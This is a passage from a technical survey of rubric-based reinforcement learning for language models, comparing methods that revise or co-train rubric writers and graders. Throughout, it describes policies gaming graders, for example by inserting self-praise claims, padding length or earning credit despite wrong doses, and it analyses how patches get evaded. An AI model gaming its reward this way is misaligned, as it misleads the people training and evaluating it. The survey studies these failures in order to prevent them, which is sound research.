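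The paper reports that the defence made training more stable and allowed longer runs, but it gives no measurements comparing runs with and without the defence. The model's average on seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction-following rose from 65.3 to 70.5. That gain reflects the whole training method, so it doesn't show how much the defence contributed.

### Finding missing criteria in pairs of answers

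OnlineRubrics, the method that Rezaei and colleagues published in October 2025, automates the search for missing criteria. For each prompt, a training step works as follows:

1. The current policy writes answers, and so does a control policy, which is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step.
2. o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, compares eight pairs of answers, one from each policy. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria.
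3. Another model call merges overlapping criteria and combines their weights.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the current policy's answers against the original and new criteria together.
5. GRPO updates the policy.

The prompt tells o3-mini to look for gaming as well as merits, and to draw every new criterion from something in one of the two answers, not from its own knowledge. This keeps the criteria relevant, but o3-mini can easily miss a fault that both answers share. In the published algorithm, the list of new criteria starts empty at every step, so o3-mini has to write new ones each time a training prompt comes up.

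The group trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for three passes through each of two datasets with human-written rubrics. One has 1,500 general prompts with about 10 criteria each, and the other has 1,864 expert science and mathematics problems with 18 each. They compared OnlineRubrics with using the human rubrics alone, adding the same general criteria to every rubric, and using criteria that o3-mini wrote after seeing only one answer. The first five rows of the table cover general prompts, and the last four cover expert problems.

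| Test | Untrained | Human rubrics | Plus general criteria | Plus criteria from single answers | OnlineRubrics, initial model as control | OnlineRubrics, previous step as control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rubric score | 55.4 | 61.0 | 59.4 | 62.9 | 62.7 | 63.2 |
| General win rate | 39.0 | 62.2 | 59.1 | 64.9 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 30.0 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 48.1 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
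| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.3 | 29.4 | 31.5 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 50.0 | 52.4 | 53.8 | 51.1 | 55.7 | 56.5 |
| Expert rubric score | 33.6 | 39.2 | 39.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 41.5 |
| Expert win rate | 31.9 | 51.8 | 53.3 | 57.1 | 61.0 | 56.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 34.7 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 33.6 | 37.6 | 38.1 |
| GSM8K | 79.2 | 79.9 | 80.1 | 78.3 | 80.0 | 80.5 |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 8%" over fixed rubrics is the rise in the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%. After correction for length, the same policy gained only 2.4 points and did about as well as the one trained with general criteria, so longer answers may account for much of the gain. On the two tests with answer keys, GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K, the gains were 1.9 and 0.6 points.

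Li and colleagues tested OnlineRubrics as an alternative to their own method and got mixed results. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, OnlineRubrics scored higher than fixed checklists on Arena-Hard-2.0 (6.8 to 5.3) but lower on InfoBench, a test of following detailed instructions (80.4 to 83.3). The checklists were machine-written, so they may have been a worse starting point than human rubrics.

### What the bound on missing criteria assumes

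Rezaei's bound on the error in one update can show how much a new criterion helps. Let $g_U$ be the direction of the update under the true reward and $g_R$ the direction under the rubric. If $w_I$ lists the weights of the missing criteria, then

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert \;\le\; S\,\lVert w_I\rVert_1, \qquad S=\sqrt{E\,\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}$$

Here $\lVert w_I\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights of the missing criteria, ignoring their signs. If these criteria are worth 10 points in total, adding one worth 3 lowers the bound from $10S$ to $7S$.

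Besides correct grading, the calculation assumes that the new criterion really belongs to the true reward, with the right weight. Without the assumptions about belonging and grading, the same argument gives

$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert \;\le\; S\Big(\lVert w_I\rVert_1+\lVert w_A\rVert_1+\sum_k |w_k|\sqrt{\varepsilon_k}\Big)$$

Here $w_A$ lists the weights of added criteria that don't belong. The sum covers the sound criteria in the rubric, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the share of answers on which the grader gets criterion $k$ wrong. Adding a 3-point criterion that doesn't belong raises the bound from $10S$ to $13S$. If the grader is wrong 8% of the time on sound criteria worth 40 points, the last term is about 11, which is more than the missing criteria contribute. A developer might then gain more from a better grader than from new criteria.

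Lowering the bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error either. Suppose a rubric has no criterion to reward thoroughness or penalize padding. The two matter equally and both increase with length, so the omissions roughly cancel. If the developer adds only the criterion for thoroughness, the bound falls by half, but the rubric now rewards length.

### Penalising faults with positive weights

OnlineRubrics can't give a new criterion a negative weight, because its prompts for writing and merging criteria both require positive integers. The human experts' weights run from −10 to 10. A new criterion can still penalise a fault by rewarding its absence. Under GRPO, "Avoids giving a wrong dose", worth 5 points, gives the policy the same training signal as a 5-point penalty for a wrong dose.

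The restriction therefore matters only if it leads the model to look for merits and overlook faults. The prompt does instruct the model to identify the ways one response is better than the other. In one published example, the user wants an economical way to make a chemical from glyoxal and a list of the hazards. The experts' rubric contains six penalties, including −10 for proposing an impossible molecule. With the initial model as the control, o3-mini added thirteen criteria, eight of which call for more material, such as purification steps and advice on scaling up. Only two are mainly about avoiding something. One requires concision, the other forbids switching languages, and each is worth 3 points.

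One example can't show how common this is, but when Rezaei's group sorted its rubric changes by theme, holistic and anti-gaming criteria made up only 7.7% of the samples. If most new criteria reward extra content, revision can worsen the imbalance between presence and absence criteria.

### How DR Tulu keeps and retires criteria

*DR Tulu* applies rubric revision to research reports. Shao and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 16,000 research sessions generated by GPT-5, then used reinforcement learning on about 9,000 prompts. For most of these prompts, GPT-4.1 wrote the initial criteria from web search results. Those criteria stay in the rubric for the whole run.

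At every step, GPT-4.1 reads the question, the current criteria, all the policy's answers and the material it found. It then writes positive criteria for useful new content and negative ones for faults that several answers share. In the paper's example, a negative criterion can discourage a policy from copying source text word for word to improve its citation score.

After GPT-4.1-mini grades the answers, a program deletes any evolving criterion on which all the answers score the same. It ranks the remaining criteria by the standard deviation of their grades and keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked. For a yes-or-no criterion that a share $p$ of the answers meets, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If one answer in sixteen gives a wrong dose, the dose criterion has a standard deviation of 0.24, while a criterion about headings that half the answers meet has one of 0.5. The program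 would drop the dose criterion first, even though it matters far more.

The program also deletes penalties that have worked, because once every answer avoids the fault, the grades for that criterion no longer vary. If the fault returns, nothing discourages it until GPT-4.1 detects it and writes the criterion again. Developers should put safety criteria in the permanent part of the rubric, where the program can't delete them.

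Revising the rubric accounts for only a small part of DR Tulu's improvement. Reinforcement learning raised its average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. In a separate comparison on three of them, removing the evolving criteria lowered the average by up to 2 points, and the gap grew as training went on. Training with random rewards did worse than training with or without the evolving criteria.

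The group also tested different kinds of fixed rubric for 500 steps, starting from an earlier checkpoint with an average score of 54.7. Criteria based on web searches raised the average to 56.7, criteria written without searching to 55.6, and one general instruction for every prompt to 54.8. Nearly all the gain from search-based criteria came from SQAv2, a test of reports on scientific literature that also scores citations. The other three scores either barely changed or fell.

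DR Tulu can improve without a strong grader or rubric writer. When Qwen3-8B was used for both, the average score rose by 4.4 points after 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 points with the OpenAI models. Shao's group also found that a higher training reward didn't always mean better benchmark results. Rewards are also hard to compare over time because the criteria change.

### A patch and its near variant

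A new criterion can stop one trick without stopping a similar one. Under the repaired fever rubric, an answer that lacks only the temperature advice, worth 2 points, scores 13/15. If the policy adds "This response is a complete guide to measuring and treating a fever", and the grader credits the temperature criterion because of that sentence, the answer scores 15/15.

The developer adds a 3-point criterion against self-praise. The answer now scores 15/18 with the claim and 16/18 without it, so the claim no longer raises the score. Then some answers appear that end with "The steps above follow paediatric guidance on measuring a temperature." The grader doesn't count this as self-praise and again gives credit for the missing advice. These answers score 18/18, and training reinforces the new wording.

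None of these studies follows a single trick through such a cycle, but similar variants have appeared in different experiments. Huang's instructions cover statements that a response "is" something good. Read literally, they would miss "The response meets the rubric criteria", which appeared in the run by Wang, Shi and colleagues, and "The assistant has demonstrated excellent skills", an example from the *CARE* paper.

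The better fix in the fever case is to rewrite the temperature criterion as "says where to place the thermometer and how to read it; claiming to cover this does not count". If the grader follows it, a response can't earn the 2 points with the claim alone, however it is worded. Some tricks do need a new constraint. In a case from *CARE*, a user asked for a sports broadcast script and the policy wrote Python code, which satisfied a criterion asking only for "a script". The method added a constraint that the script must be for a broadcast.

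A criterion can also be added too late. If all sixteen answers already contain the self-praise, a criterion against it gives them all the same grade, so the policy learns nothing from it. OnlineRubrics may also miss a trick this common. If 95% of answers from both the current and the previous policy contain it, only about 10% of pairs will differ on it. If the current policy is instead compared with an initial model that never used the trick, 95% of pairs will differ. The initial model is therefore the better control for catching established tricks, although the previous policy gave slightly better results on most benchmarks.

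### How often to revise, who approves, and when to retire

Revising the rubric at every step slows training. *CARE* compares the policy's highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a reference answer, which lengthened each training step from 318 to 449 seconds. Li's group suggests revising only periodically, or only on prompts where gaming is likely. *AMARIS* (2026), another system for revising rubrics, tells its rubric writer to avoid drastic changes while the policy is learning well.

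Even frequent revisions can take effect slowly. Li and colleagues explain that a revised checklist has no effect until its prompt comes up again, about 94 steps later in their runs. A trick can spread much faster, as it did in one of the planted-bias runs. A developer who finds a trick on several prompts should therefore add a criterion against it to every relevant rubric at once.

Whoever proposes a repair to the rubric needs to know what an honest answer looks like. In *CARE*, GPT-4.1 sees the checklist when it writes the reference answer, and two other models check that answer before training. Li and colleagues then had those two models audit the gaming that *CARE* detected. Both agreed with 95.2% of the detections when the detector had seen the reference answer, but with only 65.3% when it hadn't. These figures don't measure how much gaming the detector missed.

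False alarms can do harm because *CARE* gives a score of zero to any answer that breaks one of its anti-gaming constraints. Qwen2.5-7B-Base scored 77.4 on InfoBench when trained with these repairs but without reference answers, compared with 81.2 for a fixed checklist. With reference answers it scored 82.9, but only 80.8 when an ordinary deduction replaced the zero score, so strict enforcement helped when detection was reliable.

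Neither OnlineRubrics nor DR Tulu checks whether a new criterion leads to better answers before using it, and reading the criterion isn't enough to tell. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) added plausible but harmful criteria to standard rubrics and asked two language models to pick the better version. Given only the rubrics, the models were right less than half the time in five of six tests. On HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 40% of the time from the rubrics alone, but 91% of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy each rubric.

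Yang, Pan and colleagues test each proposed criterion with two pairs of answers. Suppose the criterion is that fever advice should cite three studies. A model writes an answer that meets it, then a version with the citations removed. It also writes the best answer it can without citations, then a version with citations added. The criterion passes only if a judge prefers the cited version in both pairs. The second pair is needed because removing something from an answer built around it often leaves a gap, even when a good answer never needed it. They designed the test for writing rubrics before training, but a developer could also use it on proposed revisions.

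Retiring criteria is less necessary than DR Tulu's rule implies. A criterion that every answer meets does not change GRPO's advantages and only adds grading time. Prohibitions are worth keeping in case the fault returns, but duplicates and criteria that fail the approval test can be removed. OnlineRubrics starts a new list at each step and DR Tulu caps its list, so Li and colleagues' criticism that earlier methods accumulate criteria without limit does not apply to these two. *AMARIS* keeps a permanent set of criteria alongside a small adaptive one, limits the total reward, and records lessons about criteria that the policy has gamed.

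### Higher scores and less gaming

Most of the evidence for OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu consists of benchmark scores. New criteria can raise those scores by improving the answers in new ways, even while the policy continues to game the old criteria. Rezaei's win rates are somewhat better evidence, because Gemini 2.5 Pro compared answers without seeing the rubric. They suggest that the answers were better overall, but not that the policy gamed the grader less.

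*CARE* comes closer to separating the two effects. One version only added criteria for merits that distinguished the policy's best answer from the reference answer. Its win rate rose quickly, peaked around step 200 and then fell. Another version only repaired criteria after detecting gaming, and its win rate stayed fairly steady at a lower level. The full method, which does both, kept improving throughout training. Its win rate against GPT-4.1, averaged over three runs, was 24% at step 100, 35% at step 200 and 45% at step 300. This pattern is consistent with the added criteria producing the early gains and the repairs preventing the later decline.

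The win rates probably overstate the general improvement. They come from 300 prompts drawn from the same collection as the training data, and the GPT-4.1 answers came from the model that wrote the reference answers for training. On Arena-Hard-2.0, the *CARE* policy scored only 10.7, compared with 79.3 for GPT-4. Li's group also didn't measure how much unearned credit the policy received. A more direct test would be to train policies with and without revision and track the exploitation rate at every checkpoint, along with ratings from judges who don't see the rubric.

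## Training the rubric writer or grader together with the policy

GPT-4.1 wrote new criteria throughout DR Tulu's training run, but it was no better at the job at the end than at the start. Several groups have trained the rubric writer or the grader as well, so that it can keep up with the policy. Such a run has two learners. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, learns to raise the score $S_\phi$. The rubric writer or grader, with parameters $\phi$, learns to raise a separate reward $V$:

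$$\max_\theta\; E\big[S_\phi(x,y)\big] \qquad\qquad \max_\phi\; E\big[V(\phi;\,x,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ stands for the answers the second learner trains on, usually the current policy's. Neither formula includes intended quality. The score will keep tracking quality only if $V$ rewards the second learner for that, so the main question about any of these methods is what $V$ rewards.

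*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) rewards a rubric writer for criteria that separate the policy's later answers from its earlier ones. RACE, the method in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, also rewards criteria that separate answers, but ranks those answers with the old rubric. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) combines a reward for separation with an outside ranking. Rubric-ARM, the method in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), trains both a rubric writer and a grader to reproduce preference labels. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic to find faults that an outside tool can confirm.

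| Method | Second learner | What it earns reward for | What decides which answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM | Rubric writer | Scoring one answer above another | Which answer is newer |
| RACE | Rubric writer | Scoring one answer above another | The old rubric |
| DynamicRubric | Rubric writer | Criteria that split the answers, and agreement with a ranking | A ranking of other models' answers |
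| Rubric-ARM | Rubric writer and grader | Picking the preferred answer | Preference labels |
| RLAC | Critic that writes one criterion per answer | A fault that the tool confirms | The tool |

### EvoLM and the criterion that contains the answer

Li, Xin and colleagues used a single copy of Qwen3-8B as both policy and rubric writer, with different prompts for the two roles. Training alternates between 50 steps for the policy and 50 for the rubric writer. A much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, does all the grading and never changes. To train the writer, the method pairs a current answer $a^+$ with an answer $a^-$ to the same question from 20 to 100 steps earlier. A new rubric $r$ earns

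$$V = 0.7\,\big[J(r,a^+) - J(r,a^-)\big] + 0.3\,F(r)$$

where $J$ is the grader's score between 0 and 1, and $F$ is 1 if the rubric has a valid format. A valid rubric that gives the later answer 0.9 and the earlier one 0.6 earns 0.51.

This reward assumes that the policy keeps improving. If a run has passed the point of divergence, the later answers are the gamed ones, and the writer is rewarded for criteria that those answers satisfy. This is an inference from the formula, but it is plausible, since quality began to fall around step 240 in one of the *Rubric Dropout* runs. The researchers also tried two kinds of pairs that don't depend on age. In one, the worse answer responds to a guessed version of the question. In the other, the better answer comes from a policy that could see a rubric. Either kind alone led to a slightly worse policy than age-based pairs did, and mixing all three kinds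 did worse still.

A question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48 shows most clearly what the rubric writer learned. Before training, Qwen3-8B wrote five equally weighted criteria, such as using a correct method to find the maximum. After 1,000 steps, it wrote three, with 80% of the weight on one that gave the expected area, 144, and said it should follow from the perimeter. A small grader can look for 144 even if it can't check a derivation.

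The answer is right, because the best rectangle is a square with sides of 12, but the reward doesn't check this. If the model tended to calculate 140 instead, both its answers and its rubric could contain the error, because the same weights write them. If later answers gave 140 more often than earlier ones, a criterion requiring 140 would score the later answers higher, which is the order the reward favors. The policy would then get most of its points for a wrong answer. Li, Xin and colleagues don't report such a case. This training could well improve a model that is usually right about a kind of problem, but nothing in the loop would correct a model that is usually wrong.

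On questions without a single answer, the weights shifted towards what the grader could check. For a summary of how AI affects software development, two criteria about formatting and required or forbidden words got 40% of the weight each, and content got 20%. The researchers attribute the low weight on content to the small grader's difficulty in judging it. Across 100 test prompts, the share of criteria containing a specific number or phrase rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. The share containing a negation, such as "avoids", rose from 6.1% at step 100 to 19.7% at step 1,000. This partly offsets the usual excess of criteria that check for the presence of something, although the prohibitions in the software example only repeat the user's own.

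### How much EvoLM's rubrics helped

The table compares policies trained for 500 updates with different sources of reward. RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward source prefers the better of several labelled answers. Of the twelve policy tests, only AlpacaEval compares open-ended answers.

| Source of reward | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Average of 12 policy tests | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics from untrained Qwen3-8B | 26.2 | 67.5 | 45.9 |
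| Rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 36.6 | 66.7 | 45.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 86.4 | 59.7 | 28.3 |
| Rubric-ARM, already trained | 56.1 | 67.5 | 35.9 |
| Rubric writer trained first, then frozen | 46.0 | 68.3 | 35.1 |
| EvoLM | 46.0 | 69.3 | 42.2 |

EvoLM has the best average, one point above the version that trains the writer first. Half of that point comes from a single programming test, HumanEval+. On AlpacaEval, the test closest to what rubrics are for, both policies trained with an untrained model's rubrics did better.

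The test average is also a poor measure of the rubrics, because it doesn't depend much on how good they are. In one variant, the researchers gave the writer no reward for valid formatting and a simple right-or-wrong reward for the order. By the end of training, only 23% of its rubrics were valid, yet the policy averaged 69.5, slightly higher than with the full method.

Agreement with experts is better evidence. Li, Xin and colleagues took pairs of answers to HealthBench questions, ranked them with the physicians' rubrics, and checked how often other rubrics gave the same order. EvoLM's rubrics agreed on 58.4% of pairs, GPT-4.1's on 52.5% and the untrained Qwen3-8B's on 53.0%. On ResearchQA, the figures were 59.3%, 51.0% and 57.2%. Training moved the rubrics towards expert judgment, but not very far, since guessing would give about 50%. The small grader applied all of these rubrics, which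 probably lowered every figure.

### Advantage collapse under fixed alternation

A stale rubric often leads to advantage collapse, where every answer in a group gets the same score. To test whether alternating every 50 steps prevents this, the RACE researchers trained Qwen3-8B on EvoLM's schedule and checked it on the same 100 prompts at five points.

| Step | Rubrics in a valid format | Rubrics with redundant criteria | Groups with identical scores |
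|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70% | 28% | 32% |
| 400 | 87% | 16% | 27% |
| 600 | 99% | 23% | 27% |
| 800 | 95% | 21% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 23% | 44% |

Advantage collapse affected 27–32% of groups through step 800 and 44% at step 1,000. The policy's average on five tests rose only from 60.8 at step 500 to 61.0 at step 1,000.

The late jump appears at only one checkpoint of one run. With 100 prompts, sampling error alone is around 10 points either way. The share of valid rubrics fell from 95% to 82% at the same time, and a grader that can't parse a rubric may well give every answer the same score. The steady 27–32% is the more reliable result, and it means better-formed rubrics didn't make the scores more informative.

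Collapse also harms EvoLM less than the percentages suggest, because EvoLM discards groups with identical scores and samples more prompts until it has 64 usable groups. That takes about 90 prompts at a collapse rate of 29% and 114 at 44%, so the main effect is extra computation. But the policy also trains only on prompts where the responses' rubric scores differ.

### How RACE routes groups and switches phases

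Answers can get identical scores because the rubric misses real differences between them or because the policy wrote nearly the same answer eight times. A new rubric can help only if the answers differ, so RACE sorts each rollout group before using it.

RACE counts a group as uninformative if the standard deviation of its scores is at most 0.03, or if at least 70% of its pairs of answers are tied. It then measures how varied the answers in that group are, using the share of three-word sequences that are unique and the average distance between the answers' embeddings. If both are low, it skips the group. If the answers vary, it treats the rubric as the cause and saves a pair of answers for training the rubric writer. It updates the policy only on the remaining groups. The thresholds shift during training so that RACE sets aside about 20% of groups.

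The rule about ties affects more than collapse. Suppose there are eight answers to the original fever question, seven like answer A, which scores 0.8, and one like B, which scores 1.0 despite its wrong dose. Of the 28 possible pairs, 21 (75%) are tied, so RACE discards the group. Ordinary GRPO would have given B an advantage of about 2.6 and reinforced the wrong dose. RACE avoids that here, but it would also discard a group in which one answer was the first to do something right.

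RACE switches from training the policy to training the rubric writer when about 40% of recent groups have a high average score and little variation. It switches back once the writer's average reward over five steps is no more than 0.005 above its average over the previous five. RACE also adjusts these thresholds during training, aiming for 25 policy steps and 12 rubric steps per cycle. In the main run, the policy phases averaged 27.0 steps in the first half and 21.4 in the second, so the method is close to a fixed schedule with some variation in phase length. By 500 policy updates, it had made 200 rubric updates, compared with EvoLM's 500.

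### RACE rewards the new rubric for keeping the old order

The saved pair consists of the answer that scored highest under the old rubric, $y^+$, and the one that scored lowest, $y^-$. Let $m_{\text{old}}$ be the difference between their scores. The rubric writer proposes eight new rubrics for the prompt, and the frozen grader scores both answers under each. If $m$ is the new difference, the rubric earns

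$$V = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{m}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\;0.05)},\;-1,\;1\right)$$

In the fever group, $y^+$ is the answer with the wrong dose and $m_{\text{old}}$ is 0.2. Suppose the new rubrics include the repaired one, with its 5-point penalty for wrong doses. If the grader applies it correctly, B scores 0.67 and A scores 0.87. The new difference is −0.2, so the repaired rubric gets a reward of −1, the lowest possible, while a rubric that leaves out doses and gives more weight to temperature advice gets +1.

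More generally, suppose the old rubric orders pairs of some kind correctly with probability $p$. A new rubric that always favours the truly better answer earns some reward $s$ when the saved order is right and $-s$ when it is wrong. Its expected reward is

$$p\,s - (1-p)\,s = (2p-1)\,s$$

At $p = 0.7$ this is $0.4s$, so occasional mistakes weaken the signal but don't reverse it. At $p = 0.3$ it is $-0.4s$, and training pushes the writer away from good rubrics. So the loop should improve a ranking that is mostly correct and entrench one that is mostly wrong. This is an inference from the reward, and the RACE paper doesn't test it. Testing it would require having experts label a sample of the saved pairs and separately tracking those that the old rubric ranked wrongly.

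The way RACE selects pairs makes the problem more likely. It saves pairs from groups where the old rubric barely separated the answers, which is where the rubric's ranking is least reliable. If every answer in a group has the same score, a fixed tie-breaking rule picks the "better" one. Differences below 0.025 made up only 5.2% of the cases the researchers examined, which is surprising because about a quarter of all rollout groups had identical scores.

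The reward also has an upper limit, which a new rubric can reach just by reproducing the old difference if that difference was at least 0.05. Only 12% of the rewards examined reached either limit, so most new rubrics separated their pair by less than the old rubric had, or by less than 0.05. Chance explains some of this, because RACE picks the highest and lowest scores in each group, and both are partly luck.

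### RACE's results

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* reports that its method, RACE, averaged 73.0 on eight tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning and knowledge, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM. RACE scored higher on all eight. More than half of the total gain came from BBH, a reasoning test (4.7 points), and PopQA, a test of factual recall (3.3 points). The RACE figures are averages of three runs, while the EvoLM figures come from EvoLM's own paper. None of the eight tests involves open-ended answers.

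Removing parts of the method gave these results:

| Version | Average of 8 policy tests | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full RACE | 73.0 | 49.2 |
| All groups update the policy | 70.8 | 48.7 |
| Writer trains on random prompts, not saved failures | 71.4 | 47.9 |
| Random phase lengths | 71.4 | 45.3 |
| Fixed phases of 50 steps, with routing | 71.3 | 44.3 |
| Thresholds that don't adapt | 72.1 | 47.1 |

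Filtering the policy's groups seems to matter most for the policy, while the timing of phases seems to matter most for the rubrics. But the fixed schedule in this comparison has phases of 50 steps each, so it differs from RACE in the length and ratio of its phases as well as in being fixed. Comparing RACE with fixed phases of 25 and 12 steps would show whether the switching rule itself helps.

RACE is also sensitive to its settings. With target phases of 10 and 5 steps, its average fell to 71.4, about the same as EvoLM's. The average also fell to 71.4 when RACE aimed to set aside 10% of groups instead of 20%, mostly because the BBH score dropped from 72.3 to 63.8. A lead of 1.7 points in the average isn't large when a change of settings can move one test by 8.5 points.

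RACE's rubrics ranked labelled answers more accurately than EvoLM's, which is some evidence against a general decline in ranking accuracy. On RewardBench 2, RACE scored 49.2% and EvoLM 46.0%. RACE did better in five of the six categories but worse on safety, where it scored 41.6% to EvoLM's 43.5%. On JudgeBench, another set of labelled comparisons, the RACE researchers report 35.0% for RACE and 32.2% for EvoLM. But Li, Xin and colleagues report 44.4% for their own rubrics with the same small grader, so the two groups must have measured something differently.

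Advantage collapse persisted in RACE, affecting 24.5% of groups overall with no upward trend. In 95.5% of the collapsed groups, every answer scored at least 0.8. The average spread of scores within groups shrank from 0.073 to 0.064 over training. RACE's rubrics adapted to the policy enough to keep collapse from becoming more common, but not enough to eliminate it.

### DynamicRubric separates first and then checks the direction

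In EvoLM and RACE, the rubric writer sees only the question. The DynamicRubric researchers, at Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat, also show it the eight answers it has to tell apart. It writes yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5, and a frozen model applies them. If a share $\bar v_k$ of the answers meets criterion $k$, the reward for separation is

$$V_{\text{sep}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\bar v_k(1-\bar v_k)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

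As in POW3R, a criterion counts most when half the answers meet it. This reward ignores whether meeting the criterion makes an answer better or worse. "States a wrong dose" and "avoids a wrong dose" split the answers equally well, so they earn the same reward, but they would train the policy to do opposite things.

The researchers get the direction from Nectar, a public dataset with seven ranked answers per prompt. The writer drafts its rubric from the policy's answers, and the frozen model then applies the same rubric to the seven ranked ones, which the writer hasn't seen. With $S_i$ for the score of the answer in place $i$, the writer also earns

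$$V_{\text{anchor}} = \sum_{i<j} \frac{\log\sigma(S_i-S_j)}{(j-i)\,2^{\,i-1}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Putting first and second place in the right order counts 32 times as much as doing so for sixth and seventh. Hiding the ranked answers is a sensible precaution, because a writer that saw them could pick out some accidental feature of the winner. GPT-4 made Nectar's rankings in 2023, however, so the direction comes from an older model's taste, not from people.

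In an ablation on six sets of labelled comparisons, rubric writers trained with both rewards averaged 58.1% accuracy, those trained only on separation averaged 56.9%, and those trained only on the ranking averaged 52.7%. The separation result is surprising because that reward doesn't depend on which response scores higher. It probably works because language models already tend to phrase criteria so that "yes" is good. Ties also count as errors, so a writer can gain accuracy just by producing fewer of them. For example, a rubric that ties on 40% of pairs and is right on 60% of the others scores 36%. Breaking the ties with the same skill raises that to 60%, although the rubric's judgment is no better. The ranking may matter more in longer runs, where training has time to weaken the model's tendency to phrase criteria this way.

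The policy tests were more relevant than EvoLM's because all four compare open-ended answers. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 38.5% to 67.1%, compared with 58.5% for a policy trained on fixed rubrics from a model with 235 billion parameters. On Arena-Hard 2.0 it rose from 9.0% to 21.0%, compared with 15.7% for the fixed-rubric policy. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged these answers, and the methods ranked in the same order when GPT-4.1 was the judge. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training the writer, because the fixed rubrics came from a writer that never saw the answers.

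A second experiment is more relevant to co-adaptation. After one round of training, the researchers updated the policy again, either with the existing rubric writer or with one retrained on the new policy's answers. The retrained writer led to larger gains on all four tests. When they kept training the writer on the original policy's answers, it sometimes got worse at ranking.

WeChat now uses a model trained this way to answer all requests in its AI search, tens of millions a day. In a live comparison, people using this model searched more, stayed longer and gave more positive reactions than people using the previous one. The researchers withhold the figures. Longer visits can also mean either that the answers are better or only that they are more engaging.

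### Preference labels and outside validators

Rubric-ARM gets its training signal entirely from labelled data. The rubric writer receives only the prompt, the grader compares two answers using the rubric, and both get a reward of 1 if the grader picks the answer labelled as better. Because the writer doesn't have the answers, it can't simply use the rubric to tell the grader which one to pick. Both can still learn a bias in the labels, such as a preference for long answers.

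Xu and colleagues train the grader first, on one saved rubric per example, and then alternate. They justify this order by the noise in each learner's updates. Let $p(r)$ be the chance that the grader is right under rubric $r$, and $u_r$ the gradient of the log-probability of writing that rubric. The variance of the writer's update is

$$E\big[p(r)\,(1-p(r))\,\lVert u_r\rVert^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}_r\big(p(r)\,u_r\big)$$

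The first noise term comes from the grader's uncertainty, and the second from differences between rubrics. Training the grader on a saved rubric removes the second term. Concluding that the writer's updates are noisier overall also requires assuming that the writer's gradients aren't much smaller than the grader's.

Rubric-ARM beat earlier judges by an average of 4.7% on tests of preference ranking. Its rubric writer and judge finish training before the policy starts, so they adapt to each other but not to the policy. This rules out a feedback loop with the policy, but the labels they train on cover other models' answers and may not cover tricks the policy discovers later.

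RLAC does train against the policy. For each answer, the critic names one thing that is likely to be wrong, and a validator outside the loop checks it. If the fault is real, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. Otherwise the policy earns 1 and the critic 0. With $R(y,c) = 1$ when answer $y$ passes check $c$, the two learners play

$$\max_{\text{policy}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\; E\big[R(y,c)\big]$$

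A perfect critic would find a fault in any answer that had one, so the policy would earn reward only for faultless answers. The critic gains nothing by inventing faults, because the validator would reject them.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested this on short biographies, using a program that checks facts against Wikipedia as the validator. In eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact during training achieved 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many validator calls. Correct facts per biography rose from 22.5 to 24.3 while incorrect ones fell from 12.0 to 3.0, so the policy didn't improve merely by saying less. But the same program measured the results on the 50 test subjects, so a policy that had learned to exploit the program's errors would look equally good.

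An all-or-nothing reward penalizes errors much more heavily than a typical medical rubric does. If an answer grows from 10 claims to 30, with 2% of claims wrong, it loses only about 1 point out of 100 for correctness under the rubric, but it would lose 27 under an all-or-nothing reward with a critic that catches every error.

RLAC works only for faults that an external check can confirm. A drug reference could show that the dose in the fever answer was wrong, but not that the answer was too long for a worried parent to use. RLAC also gives no credit for merits, and it treats a wrong birth year and a dangerous dose as equal failures.

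### What older theories suggest

Researchers had studied rules that change the behaviour they measure long before anyone trained a rubric writer. In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Moritz Hardt and colleagues describe a jury that publishes a classifier $f$, and a contestant who then changes features $x$ to features $x'$ that maximise

$$f(x') - c(x,x')$$

where $c$ is the cost of the change. If applicants need a true score of 60 and anyone can inflate a score by 10 points at an acceptable cost, the jury should set the bar at 70. A jury that plans for gaming can therefore do better than one that fits its rule to honest data. The penalty on drift in rubric training resembles the cost $c$, but the analogy is loose in an important respect. In Hardt's model, changing the features never changes what the contestant deserves, whereas a policy often raises its score by writing better answers. A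 rubric writer can't just raise the bar for everyone.

*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, deals with repeated retraining. Let $D(\phi)$ be the data that appear once a model with parameters $\phi$ is in use, and $\ell(z;\phi)$ the loss on an example $z$. The paper distinguishes two kinds of solution:

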